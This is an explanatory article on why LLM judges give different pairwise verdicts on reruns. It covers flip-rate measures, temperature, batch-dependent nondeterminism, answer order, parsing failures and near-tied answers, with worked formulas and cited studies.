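# Why an LLM judge reverses its own pairwise verdicts: sampling noise, near-tied answers, answer order and prompt wording

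## What does it mean for an LLM judge to reverse its own verdict?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate text, usually written by other language models. In a pairwise judgment, the model receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. Developers use LLM judges when there is no answer key and human raters would be too slow or expensive. A judge sometimes reverses its verdict, picking the other answer when it receives the same question and the same two answers again. The reversal could come from randomness in how the model generates text, two answers of nearly equal quality, the order in which the prompt presents them, or the wording of the instructions.

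Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic description of LLM judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They described three versions (comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution) and checked the verdicts against human ones. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The paper also reports an early example of a reversal, in which GPT-4 preferred one answer and then preferred the other after the two swapped places.

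Many public rankings of models now rely on pairwise verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model, and the win rate determines the model's rank. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of office work, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and returns the preferred one or a tie, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The verdicts then go into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy wherever a ground truth exists, which is some reason to trust such rankings in aggregate. Averaging also hides a good deal of instability in individual verdicts. When Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still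 Unstable*, ran the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times over all of Arena-Hard, individual verdicts changed, but no model went from beating the reference overall to losing to it.

Other uses average over fewer verdicts. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, a verdict can serve as the reward on tasks that no program can check. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces a scoring prompt for this purpose, which has a judge compare the model's answer with a high-quality reference answer. If the judge reverses its verdict, the same answer gets a different reward. Safety evaluators also use pairwise verdicts. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven judges decide which of two responses was safer, or whether they tied, on prompts about subjects such as self-harm and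 misinformation.

### From the template to a verdict

Every judging call starts from a template, a set of fixed instructions with slots for the question and the two answers, and templates differ a lot. With the Arena-Hard template, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reprints, the judge must first write its own answer to the question, then compare both assistants' answers with it, correct any mistakes, and weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision. It then picks a verdict from a graded scale that starts at "significantly better" for assistant A. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, used a much shorter template for choosing among five answers. The judge must assess accuracy, utility and relevance, disregard length and position, and give the letter of the best response before explaining the choice.

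An LLM generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) formalizes a pairwise judge this way. Each token is drawn from a distribution that depends on the question, the two answers and the tokens generated so far, and the verdict is extracted from the finished sequence. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, though in practice reruns still occasionally differ. At higher settings it sometimes picks less likely tokens, and when the judge reasons before it decides, one different word early on can lead the rest of the reasoning to a different winner.

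A verdict is a random sample from the judge's output distribution. For two answers X and Y, shown in a fixed order with a fixed prompt template, the choice probability p is the probability that the judge picks X. If p is 0.9, the judge will pick X in 90% of calls over the long run and Y in the other 10%. This idea is common in the literature. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty describe any single output as one draw from the model's distribution, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the same notation for judges that decide whether a response meets a given criterion.

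One verdict doesn't reveal p, but repeating the call many times gives an estimate. If the judge outputs its verdict without reasoning first, the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdict tokens are the choice probabilities, so repeated calls aren't needed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared keeping only the most likely judgment with averaging all the options, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 cases, so p contains information that a single verdict loses.

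### Two measures with one name

Papers report instability as a "flip rate", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls a judge 50 times on a question and measures how often its verdict differs from the most common one. If 45 of the 50 calls name X and 5 name Y, this rate, the minority share, is 10%. With two possible verdicts, its long-run value is the smaller of their probabilities, min(p, 1−p).

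Ayyagari's flip rate is the disagreement rate, the fraction of pairs of runs that contradict each other. Two independent calls disagree if one names X and the other names Y. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1−p), so the long-run rate is 2p(1−p). If a of R repeats name X, the estimate is the number of disagreeing pairs of calls, a(R−a), divided by the number of all pairs, R(R−1)/2. The same 45-to-5 split gives 225 disagreeing pairs out of 1,225, or about 18%. Vote Change, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant use, is also a disagreement rate, since it is the percentage of judgments that change from one run to another.

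A few values show how much the measures differ. The last two columns add another measure, the chance that all repeats agree.

| p | Minority share | Disagreement rate | Three repeats all agree | Ten repeats all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 73% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

For a fairly stable judge the disagreement rate is nearly double the minority share. At p = 0.5 they coincide. Unanimity depends heavily on the number of repeats, so a figure like the one in *Rating Roulette* (2025), where the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of MT-Bench cases, means little without the "three". (With two possible verdicts the chance that three calls agree is 1−3p(1−p), and 61.3% would then correspond to a disagreement rate of about 26%. Ties would change the conversion.)

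Yagubyan's mean flip rate of 13.6% is a minority share, but Yagubyan interprets it as a disagreement rate, writing that "roughly one in seven evaluations would change if re-run". The disagreement rate is the chance that a rerun differs from the run before it, and here it lies between 14% and 24%, depending on how the instability is spread over the questions. Ayyagari's 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard is also called a flip rate, but it isn't comparable with Yagubyan's figure because the measure, judges, answers and temperature settings all differ.

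The minority share is also biased when there are few repeats. It comes out too low for an evenly split judge, because chance usually gives one side a majority. When p is exactly 0.5, the minority share averages about 38% over ten repeats and 44% over fifty. The disagreement rate, computed from pairs of calls as above, does not have this bias.

Allowing ties raises the maximum possible flip rate. If the judge returns X, Y and tie one third of the time each, two thirds of the calls differ from whichever verdict is most common, and the disagreement rate is also two thirds. Yagubyan found a question with a flip rate of 56% and called it worse than an even split. With only two outcomes, the minority share can't exceed 50%, so some of the verdicts must have been ties. The flip rate also depends on whether a change from X to a tie counts as a flip. Ayyagari counts it as a full flip, the same as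 a change from X to Y.

### What stays fixed decides what a flip can mean

A verdict flips when the judge picks a different answer, whatever order the answers are shown in. If a judge picks the first answer shown, and picks the first again after the two are swapped, it has chosen a different answer each time, so this counts as a flip.

If a study holds answer order and template fixed across all repeats, any difference between calls is sampling noise, the variation between calls that are identical in everything the experimenter controls. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, for example, shuffled the answers once per question, kept that order for all 100 calls and varied only the random seed. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the reference answer always came first. Yagubyan randomised the order from call to call, so the flip rate included any effect of order as well as the noise. Artificial Analysis samples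 one judge from a panel of three different models for each comparison, so a repeat could use a different judge.

Even when answer order is fixed across repeats, it can affect how often the verdict flips, because it can change p. Suppose a judge picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.6 when X comes second. Two repeats will disagree 18% of the time with X first and 48% of the time with X second, so the same judge appears noisier on the same answers when X comes second. The wording of the prompt template can also change p, and the flip rate rises as p moves towards one half and falls as it moves away.

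There is an exact way to separate this noise from the effect of changing a condition. Let p₁ be the probability of picking X under one condition and p₂ the probability under another. The conditions may be two orders, two templates, or any other two settings. Take one call from each. They disagree with probability

p₁(1−p₂) + p₂(1−p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂.

Two calls that share a condition disagree with probability 2p₁(1−p₁) or 2p₂(1−p₂), and the average of these is

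p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂².

Subtracting the average from the expression above it leaves p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂², which equals (p₁ − p₂)². The disagreement rate is therefore higher between conditions than within them, by the square of the difference between the choice probabilities. The derivation assumes independent calls. If a provider's cache returned a stored verdict, it would break that assumption and, as Ayyagari notes for reruns, make the judge look more consistent than it is.

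With the earlier values, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, two calls in opposite orders disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Two calls in the same order disagree with average probability (0.18 + 0.48)/2 = 0.33. The excess is 0.09, the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂. A verdict that changes between one call in each order may therefore reflect sampling noise instead of order, since calls in the same order would disagree 33% of the time on average. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses the term in a third way, defining a "position flip rate" as the share of items on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. If the judge has any sampling noise, a rate computed from single calls includes that noise as well as the effect of position.

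If the order is random on every call, as in Yagubyan's design, only half of all pairs of calls share an order. The pooled figure therefore includes half of the excess (0.33 + 0.045 = 0.375), but it doesn't show how much of the total is excess.

Because the difference is squared, modest effects barely change the flip count. A shift of 0.1 in the choice probability adds one percentage point of disagreement, while a shift of 0.3 adds nine. Squaring also keeps effects in opposite directions from cancelling when averaged over many pairs. A plain average of the differences can be zero even when order affects the judge on every pair. The excess is also a better guide to the size of an effect than whether the majority verdict changed. If a new template moves p from 0.52 to 0.48, the majority verdict changes but the excess is only 0.0016. A move from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the majority verdict unchanged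 but produces an excess of 0.09.

The result also holds for judges that may return a tie. The excess is then half the sum of the squared differences between each verdict's probabilities under the two conditions. For example, if a judge returns X, Y and tie with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under one template and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 under another, the excess is half of (0.04 + 0 + 0.04), or 0.04. This matches the difference between the disagreement rates, which are 0.64 for calls from different templates and 0.60 on average for calls that share a template. With only two verdicts, the two squared differences are equal, so the formula reduces to (p₁−p₂)².

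### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

None of these quantities measures whether the judge is right. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out that a reliable model can be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the answer in position A, which would agree with itself perfectly on reruns while ignoring quality. Zheng and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent across the two orders, but cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy. Similarly, p = 0.9 means that this judge, with this template and this order, will pick X 90% of the time, not that X has a 90% chance of being the better answer. A high flip rate doesn't show that the judge is wrong, either. If X and Y are equally good and the template forbids ties, a judge that picks each half the time has the highest flip rate possible with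 only two verdicts available, but it has made no error because neither answer is better.

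## Where does the randomness come from when nothing in the prompt changes?

Two identical calls can return different verdicts because the model draws its tokens at random or because the server computes slightly different probabilities each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not the differences in computation. A verdict can also appear to flip because the output is cut off at its length limit before the verdict, a script parses the verdict incorrectly, or the provider replaces the model between calls.

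### Drawing the verdict token

The simplest case is a judge that returns its verdict as a single token without reasoning first. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible verdict, and the temperature determines how those scores become probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the rule out. If aᵢ is the logit of verdict i, then at temperature T the judge returns i with probability

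exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T).

With two verdicts, the odds of X over Y are exp((a_X − a_Y)/T), where a_X and a_Y are the verdicts' logits and T is the temperature, so halving the temperature squares the odds. A judge that picks X with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 has odds of 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1 and the probability is 0.69. Temperature changes how often the judge returns the less likely verdict, but it doesn't change which verdict is less likely, because dividing both logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

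The formula gives these disagreement rates for three pairs, labelled by their choice probability at temperature 1:

| p at temperature 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 3.4% | 43% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 18% | 44% |

Lowering the temperature stabilizes clear preferences first. According to Li and colleagues, the most common temperatures for LLM judges are 0.1 and 1.0. At 0.1, a pair with p = 0.9 is stable for practical purposes, while a pair with p = 0.51 is still close to a coin flip.

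Another setting, top-p, can hide noise completely. It limits sampling to only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to reach a given total probability. Li and colleagues set it to 0.95 throughout. If one verdict has a probability of 0.96, the other is never sampled and the judge looks perfectly consistent.

### Sampled reasoning

Many prompt templates ask the judge to reason before giving its verdict. The judge then samples hundreds of tokens instead of one, and each token changes the probabilities of those that follow. If the judge happens to start with an error in answer X, it may focus on that error and choose Y.

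When a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, temperature can change which verdict is most common. Suppose the judge has three ways to start its explanation, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to X and the other two always lead to Y. At temperature zero the judge always takes the first opening and picks X. At temperature 1 it picks Y in 60% of calls. A verdict that is stable at temperature zero may therefore be the judge's minority verdict at a higher temperature.

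Li and colleagues compared judges with and without this reasoning step. They used 350 questions from MT-Bench with human judgments and 150 from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and ran every condition ten times with different random seeds. Their consistency scores for pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench, where higher means steadier, were:

| Judge and prompt | T = 0.01 | T = 1.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
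| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B, reasoning first | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Reasoning lowered consistency for both judges at every temperature shown. For Qwen, part of the drop may come from failed outputs, since its error rate with reasoning was 4% at the lowest temperature and 37% at the highest. Gemma's error rate was zero at temperature 1.0, but its consistency still fell from 0.99 to 0.96. Asking for reasoning also changes the wording of the prompt, so only the decline along each row, where nothing but the temperature changes, isolates the effect of sampling.

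### Reading the choice probability from the tokens

If a judge gives its verdict immediately, one call can be enough to find p, because some providers return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The evaluator converts the values at the verdict position to probabilities, adds up variants of the same label (such as "A" with and without a leading space), and rescales the total to one. If the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" are −0.36 and −1.20, the probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.30. Estimating p from fifty repeated calls would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Some providers report the values before applying the temperature, and the formula above then converts them to the setting in use.

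If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, a single call no longer reveals the choice probability p. It reveals only one value of q, the verdict token's probability given the reasoning written in that call. The choice probability p is the average of q over all the reasoning the judge might have written.

Suppose that 70% of a judge's explanations favor X and the rest favor Y, and that after any explanation the judge gives the matching verdict with probability 0.99. Then p = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. Any one call shows a q of 0.99 or 0.01, so the judge looks nearly certain although two calls disagree 42% of the time. The variance of the verdict splits exactly into two parts:

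p(1−p) = average of q(1−q) + variance of q.

The first part, 0.010 here, comes from sampling the verdict token, and the second, 0.202, comes from sampling the reasoning. About 95% of the noise therefore arises before the judge reaches its verdict. Estimating p requires fresh reasoning on every call.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the 2025 paper on averaging over the possible verdicts, found that reasoning can collapse the spread of the judgment distribution, often making the judge less accurate. This is compatible with the lower consistency that Li and colleagues measured, because a judge can give one verdict a higher probability after each explanation even if that verdict changes from one explanation to the next.

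### How much of the noise comes from temperature?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much sampling contributes to rerun variance in judges that score student essays. Most of the audit ran at temperature 0.7, but eleven judges also scored 125 essays three times each at temperature zero. Sampling at 0.7 accounted for between 38% of the variance between repeats and, for one judge that was fully deterministic at zero, 100%. The rest of the variance remained at temperature zero. The judges scored on a scale of 0 to 1,000, where small changes count towards the variance, so these shares don't translate directly into verdict flips.

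The average score barely depended on temperature, moving by at most 9 points for any judge between 0 and 0.7. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports the same pattern for a judge that scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, while the correlation between the mean scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88. The study by Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in pairwise verdicts. Without reasoning, agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench changed by no more than three percentage points between temperatures 0.01 and 3.0, even for the judge whose consistency fell from 0.98 to 0.84.

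Some measures of instability barely change with temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an "intra-pair instability" score for two Qwen3 judges at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder of its two benchmarks, the smaller judge's score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379. If that instability were mostly sampling noise, it should have grown with temperature. The paper similarly concludes that the score reflects the model's judgment rather than random variation in generation.

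An evaluator can also use a high temperature by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its LLM grader without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Items near the pass/fail boundary then changed result between identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single item over 20 runs.

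Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more stable but didn't stop them from changing. In 690 calls across two providers and five sampling configurations, verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba forced the model to take the most likely token each time. Seven borderline items can't show how common this is, but they are enough to refute the assumption that a temperature of zero makes a judge deterministic. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so this remedy can't be used with those judges.

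### What remains at temperature zero

Computers round most fractions and very large numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so a different order produces slightly different logits.

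Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable sequence in which the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish can't be the main reason the order changes, although this is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results, and a model's ordinary forward computation almost never uses operations whose order depends on which core finishes first.

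They traced the randomness to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests varies with the load. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, divide their sums differently for small and large batches to keep the hardware busy. The same judging prompt can therefore produce different logits depending on how many other people are using the server. The computation is deterministic given all the requests in the batch, but a user controls only their own.

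Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

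Changing the kernels removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence for this cause in this set-up. Their broader claim, that varying load is the main reason nearly all providers' models are nondeterministic, is an extrapolation from a mechanism that most serving systems share. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the claim and builds on the same kernels, so it isn't independent confirmation.

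Deterministic inference is also slower. On a test of 1,000 shorter outputs from a smaller model, the standard server took 26 seconds, and the deterministic version took 55, or 42 with a better attention kernel. The deterministic version doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware or with a different software version, so a provider that spreads requests over several generations of GPU could still return different verdicts.

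Expert routing may also add randomness. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. If the serving system limits how many tokens an expert can take at once, a token may go to a different expert because other users' tokens have filled the first one. Ayyagari traces this explanation to a 2023 blog post about GPT-4. However, Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its outputs were identical once the kernels were batch-invariant. Routing therefore need not add randomness of its own, although the result might differ for a provider with tight limits on its experts.

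The Feynman experiment measured changes in text, which don't always change the verdict. If a judge answers immediately, a tiny change in the logits matters only when the two verdicts are almost equally likely. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their eleven safety judges at temperature zero, most changed almost no verdicts, while Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed between 3.1% and 5.7%. A judge that reasons first can diverge from its previous run at any token. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of differing, a 300-token explanation would diverge in about 26% of reruns.

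### Ten reruns of four judges

Ayyagari measured how often temperature-zero verdicts change on standard benchmarks. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running on Google's cloud platform. The answers came from ten other configurations, some of which used the same models as the judges, and Ayyagari generated them once and reused them. On Arena-Hard, each judge compared these answers with fixed reference answers to 500 prompts and repeated each of the 5,000 comparisons ten times. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, added another 8,050 pairs. The reference answer always came first.

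Gemini 2.5 Pro's disagreement rate on Arena-Hard was 4.94%, and all of the disagreement came from 12.5% of the pairs. On those pairs, two randomly chosen runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. On the other 87.5%, all ten runs gave the same verdict.

| Judge | Disagreement, Arena-Hard | Pairs with any change | Disagreement on those pairs | Disagreement, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.29% |
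| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% | incomplete |

The judges' overall rates differ about 40-fold, nearly all because the number of pairs that change differs between judges. On the pairs that do change, the rates are all between 34% and 40%. (For the two Sonnet judges, the share of changing pairs is calculated by dividing the first column by the third.)

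Those rates are high for ten runs. A single dissenting verdict gives a disagreement rate of 20%, and a five-to-five split gives 56%. If every split from one-to-nine to nine-to-one were equally common, the average would be about 41%. Only 26% of Gemini's changing pairs had a single dissenting verdict, and in half of all its changing pairs the minority verdict appeared at least three times. If serving noise only occasionally flipped a settled verdict, most changing pairs should have just one dissenting verdict. On these pairs, the judge acts as if it were sampling its verdict with a probability well away from 0 and 1, even at temperature zero. Ayyagari treats such pairs as likely close calls but notes that an ambiguous prompt or the judge's own reasoning could also be responsible.

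The 12.5% figure is specific to ten runs. With more runs, some of the pairs that looked stable would show a changed verdict, because a judge that picks one answer with probability 0.95 still returns ten identical verdicts 60% of the time.

The winners varied much less between runs than the individual verdicts. Under all four judges, no candidate switched between beating and losing to the reference overall, and each judge ranked the same model first in every run. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same models each time. Models with similar win rates did swap places. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 0.396 and 0.393, and Gemini reversed their order in four of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

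Ayyagari doesn't establish what caused the flips. The paper offers rounding under variable batches, expert routing and hardware differences as hypotheses, since a customer of a cloud platform can't observe them. The design also leaves open other explanations for the 40-fold spread. Ayyagari didn't disable the provider's cache, which may have returned stored verdicts more often for Haiku than for the other judges. All the judges ran on one platform, so the figures can't separate a model's stability from the way that platform serves it. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, 128 tokens, and a larger one could raise or lower its flip rate.

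Haiku's 0.13% disagreement rate also shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model because the rate was about 2.9%, roughly twenty times higher, in an earlier pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The pilot compared two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, while the main experiment compared each candidate with an old reference model. The pilot also extracted the verdict from free text, while the main experiment required a structured form. Either change could explain the different rates.

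The same pilot also tested answer order by having both judges compare Flash with Flash-Lite ten times in each order. Haiku's disagreement rates in the two orders were 2.86% and 2.89%, and Gemini's were 6.2% and 7.6%. The same model won overall in every run. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models, but cautions that the two models are unequal and that a position effect may remain on near ties.

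Even for this pair of models, the disagreement rates don't support that conclusion. They compare calls made in the same order, and a judge can be equally noisy in both orders while preferring a different answer in each. If p is 0.9 with X first and 0.1 with X second, the disagreement rate is 18% in each order, although the usual verdict reverses. A position effect would make calls in opposite orders disagree more often than calls in the same order, but the pilot doesn't report disagreement between opposite orders. The stable overall winner is better evidence, but it only rules out a position effect large enough to outweigh the difference in quality between Flash and Flash-Lite across 80 prompts.

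### Flips that come from the measurement

Some changes between runs don't involve a change of preference. In the swap pilot, about 24% of Gemini's outputs contained no readable verdict. Ayyagari found that these outputs had hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict, and attributes this to the model getting stuck repeating itself, a known failure at temperature zero that the tiny reasoning budget made worse. Requiring a fixed output format, with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, eliminated almost all of these failures.

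A script can record flips that the judge never made, depending on how it treats unreadable outputs. If a judge always picks X but 24% of its outputs fail, and the script records each failure as a tie, the measured disagreement rate is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36%. Ayyagari excluded the failures instead, which avoids this error but can distort p if failures are more common with one verdict. Suppose a judge picks X and Y equally often, but 40% of its X verdicts and none of its Y verdicts are unreadable because the explanation runs too long. X then wins only 37.5% of the readable verdicts.

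In the pilot, 24% of all calls failed, and the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. Most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the rest must have lost well over a third of theirs on average. Ayyagari couldn't identify a type of prompt that accounted for this concentration.

Li and colleagues report error rates that suggest a similar problem. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-Next had an error rate of 25% on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.01 when it reasoned first, and zero when it gave only a verdict. These errors can't simply be wrong verdicts, because the verdict-only judge had none, yet it agreed with the reference labels just 58% of the time. The most likely cause is that explanations ran out of tokens. Sunkavalli's essay judges returned only a short structured score, and all 110,571 responses were readable.

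A silent model update can also look like a flip if the repeats extend over days or weeks. Many model names are aliases that a provider can point to a new version at any time. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that average essay scores shifted in every pair. The largest shift was 133 points out of 1,000, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A judge that becomes equally stricter towards both answers may still prefer the same one, so score shifts exaggerate the risk for pairwise verdicts. Some risk remains, though, because Ayyagari found that about 5 of 45 pairs of models changed order on Arena-Hard between the same two Sonnet versions.

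To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge failed all 12 checks because its provider had withdrawn access partway through the study. Subtler changes take more data to detect. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would detect four of the five version shifts with a probability of at least 86%, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Checking the reported version is not enough. It stayed constant throughout Ayyagari's experiment, but Ayyagari points out that a provider can alter how it serves a model without changing the version string.

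## Do verdicts flip because the two answers are nearly equal?

If two answers are almost equally good, a small disturbance can decide which one wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described this effect in people in 1927. He proposed that a person comparing two things, such as two weights, forms an impression of each and picks the one that makes the stronger impression. The impressions vary randomly from one occasion to the next. This variation often changes the choice when the weights are nearly equal, but almost never when one is much heavier.

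In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives almost the same curve with a simpler formula. Each item has a strength, and its chance of winning depends on the difference between its strength and its opponent's. If d is the quality gap (X's quality minus Y's), the choice probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−kd)).

The steepness k determines how strongly the choice responds to the gap. The curve is S-shaped and passes through p = 0.5 at a gap of zero, where the disagreement rate, 2p(1−p), is highest. How quickly the rate falls on either side depends on k:

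| Quality gap | p, shallow judge (k = 1) | Disagreement | p, steep judge (k = 8) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 49% | 0.88 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 47% | 0.98 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 0.9997 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 21% | 1.00 | 0% |

At a gap of 0.5, the shallow judge gives conflicting verdicts on the same pair about thirteen times as often as the steep judge. The gap alone is therefore not enough to predict how often a verdict will flip.

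For a judge that returns its verdict as a single token, k depends on the temperature and on how fast the difference between the verdicts' logits grows with the quality gap. Halving the temperature doubles k. At temperature zero, with reproducible computation, the curve becomes a step, so the judge can give the same verdict every time even on a near tie. A verdict on a near tie flips only if something differs between the calls, such as a sampled token, the answer order or the wording of the template.

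If the quality gaps in a benchmark are evenly distributed around zero, the model predicts that doubling a judge's steepness k halves the number of pairs on which its verdict changes, but the verdicts on those pairs split as evenly as before. Over ten repeats, the disagreement rate on changing pairs should be about 35% with the logistic curve, or 37% with Thurstone's normally distributed impressions, whatever the steepness. Ayyagari's four judges fit this fairly well. Their overall rates differ about 40-fold, but their rates on changing pairs are all between 34% and 40%. However, the logistic curve predicts a single dissenting verdict on 39% of the changing pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one on only 26%. A steeper curve may mean that the logits respond more strongly to quality or that the serving system adds less noise.

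The curve doesn't have to be centred on a gap of zero, either. A judge that favors long answers will pick each answer half the time when the shorter one is somewhat better, so its verdicts may flip on a pair where people see a clear winner.

### When "close" means "the verdict changed"

Ayyagari uses changing verdicts as a proxy for close calls. That is reasonable as a guess about individual pairs, but we can't use it to test whether closeness causes flips. If "close" means "the verdict changed", then verdicts change on close pairs by definition, and would do so even if the real cause were an ambiguous question or a faulty script.

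Using some of the repeats to classify the pairs and the rest to count flips doesn't solve this. Both sets of repeats estimate the same choice probability, so they will agree regardless of why that probability is close to one half. Using another judge's flips helps a little, but an ambiguous question could affect both judges.

The definition also makes closeness depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on far more of Ayyagari's Arena-Hard pairs than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If every pair whose verdict changes is close, then most of the pairs that are close for Sonnet aren't close for Haiku. Testing whether near-equality causes flips requires a measure of the gap between the two answers that doesn't come from those verdicts.

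### Measuring the gap with human ratings

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used human ratings for this purpose. They took 200 school reading passages from the CLEAR collection. Teachers had repeatedly picked the easier of two passages, and a Bradley–Terry model had turned these choices into a score for each passage. They also took 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Six small LLM judges then compared pairs of texts in both orders.

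On CLEAR, five of the six judges changed their verdict after a swap on 27% to 43% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and on 3% to 10% in the quarter with the largest. The sixth, Gemma 3 4B, changed its verdict on 91% of pairs in the first group and 54% in the second. Every judge followed the same pattern on the essays. The gap itself is a more likely explanation than differences between easy and difficult texts, since the same text can belong to both close and distant pairs.

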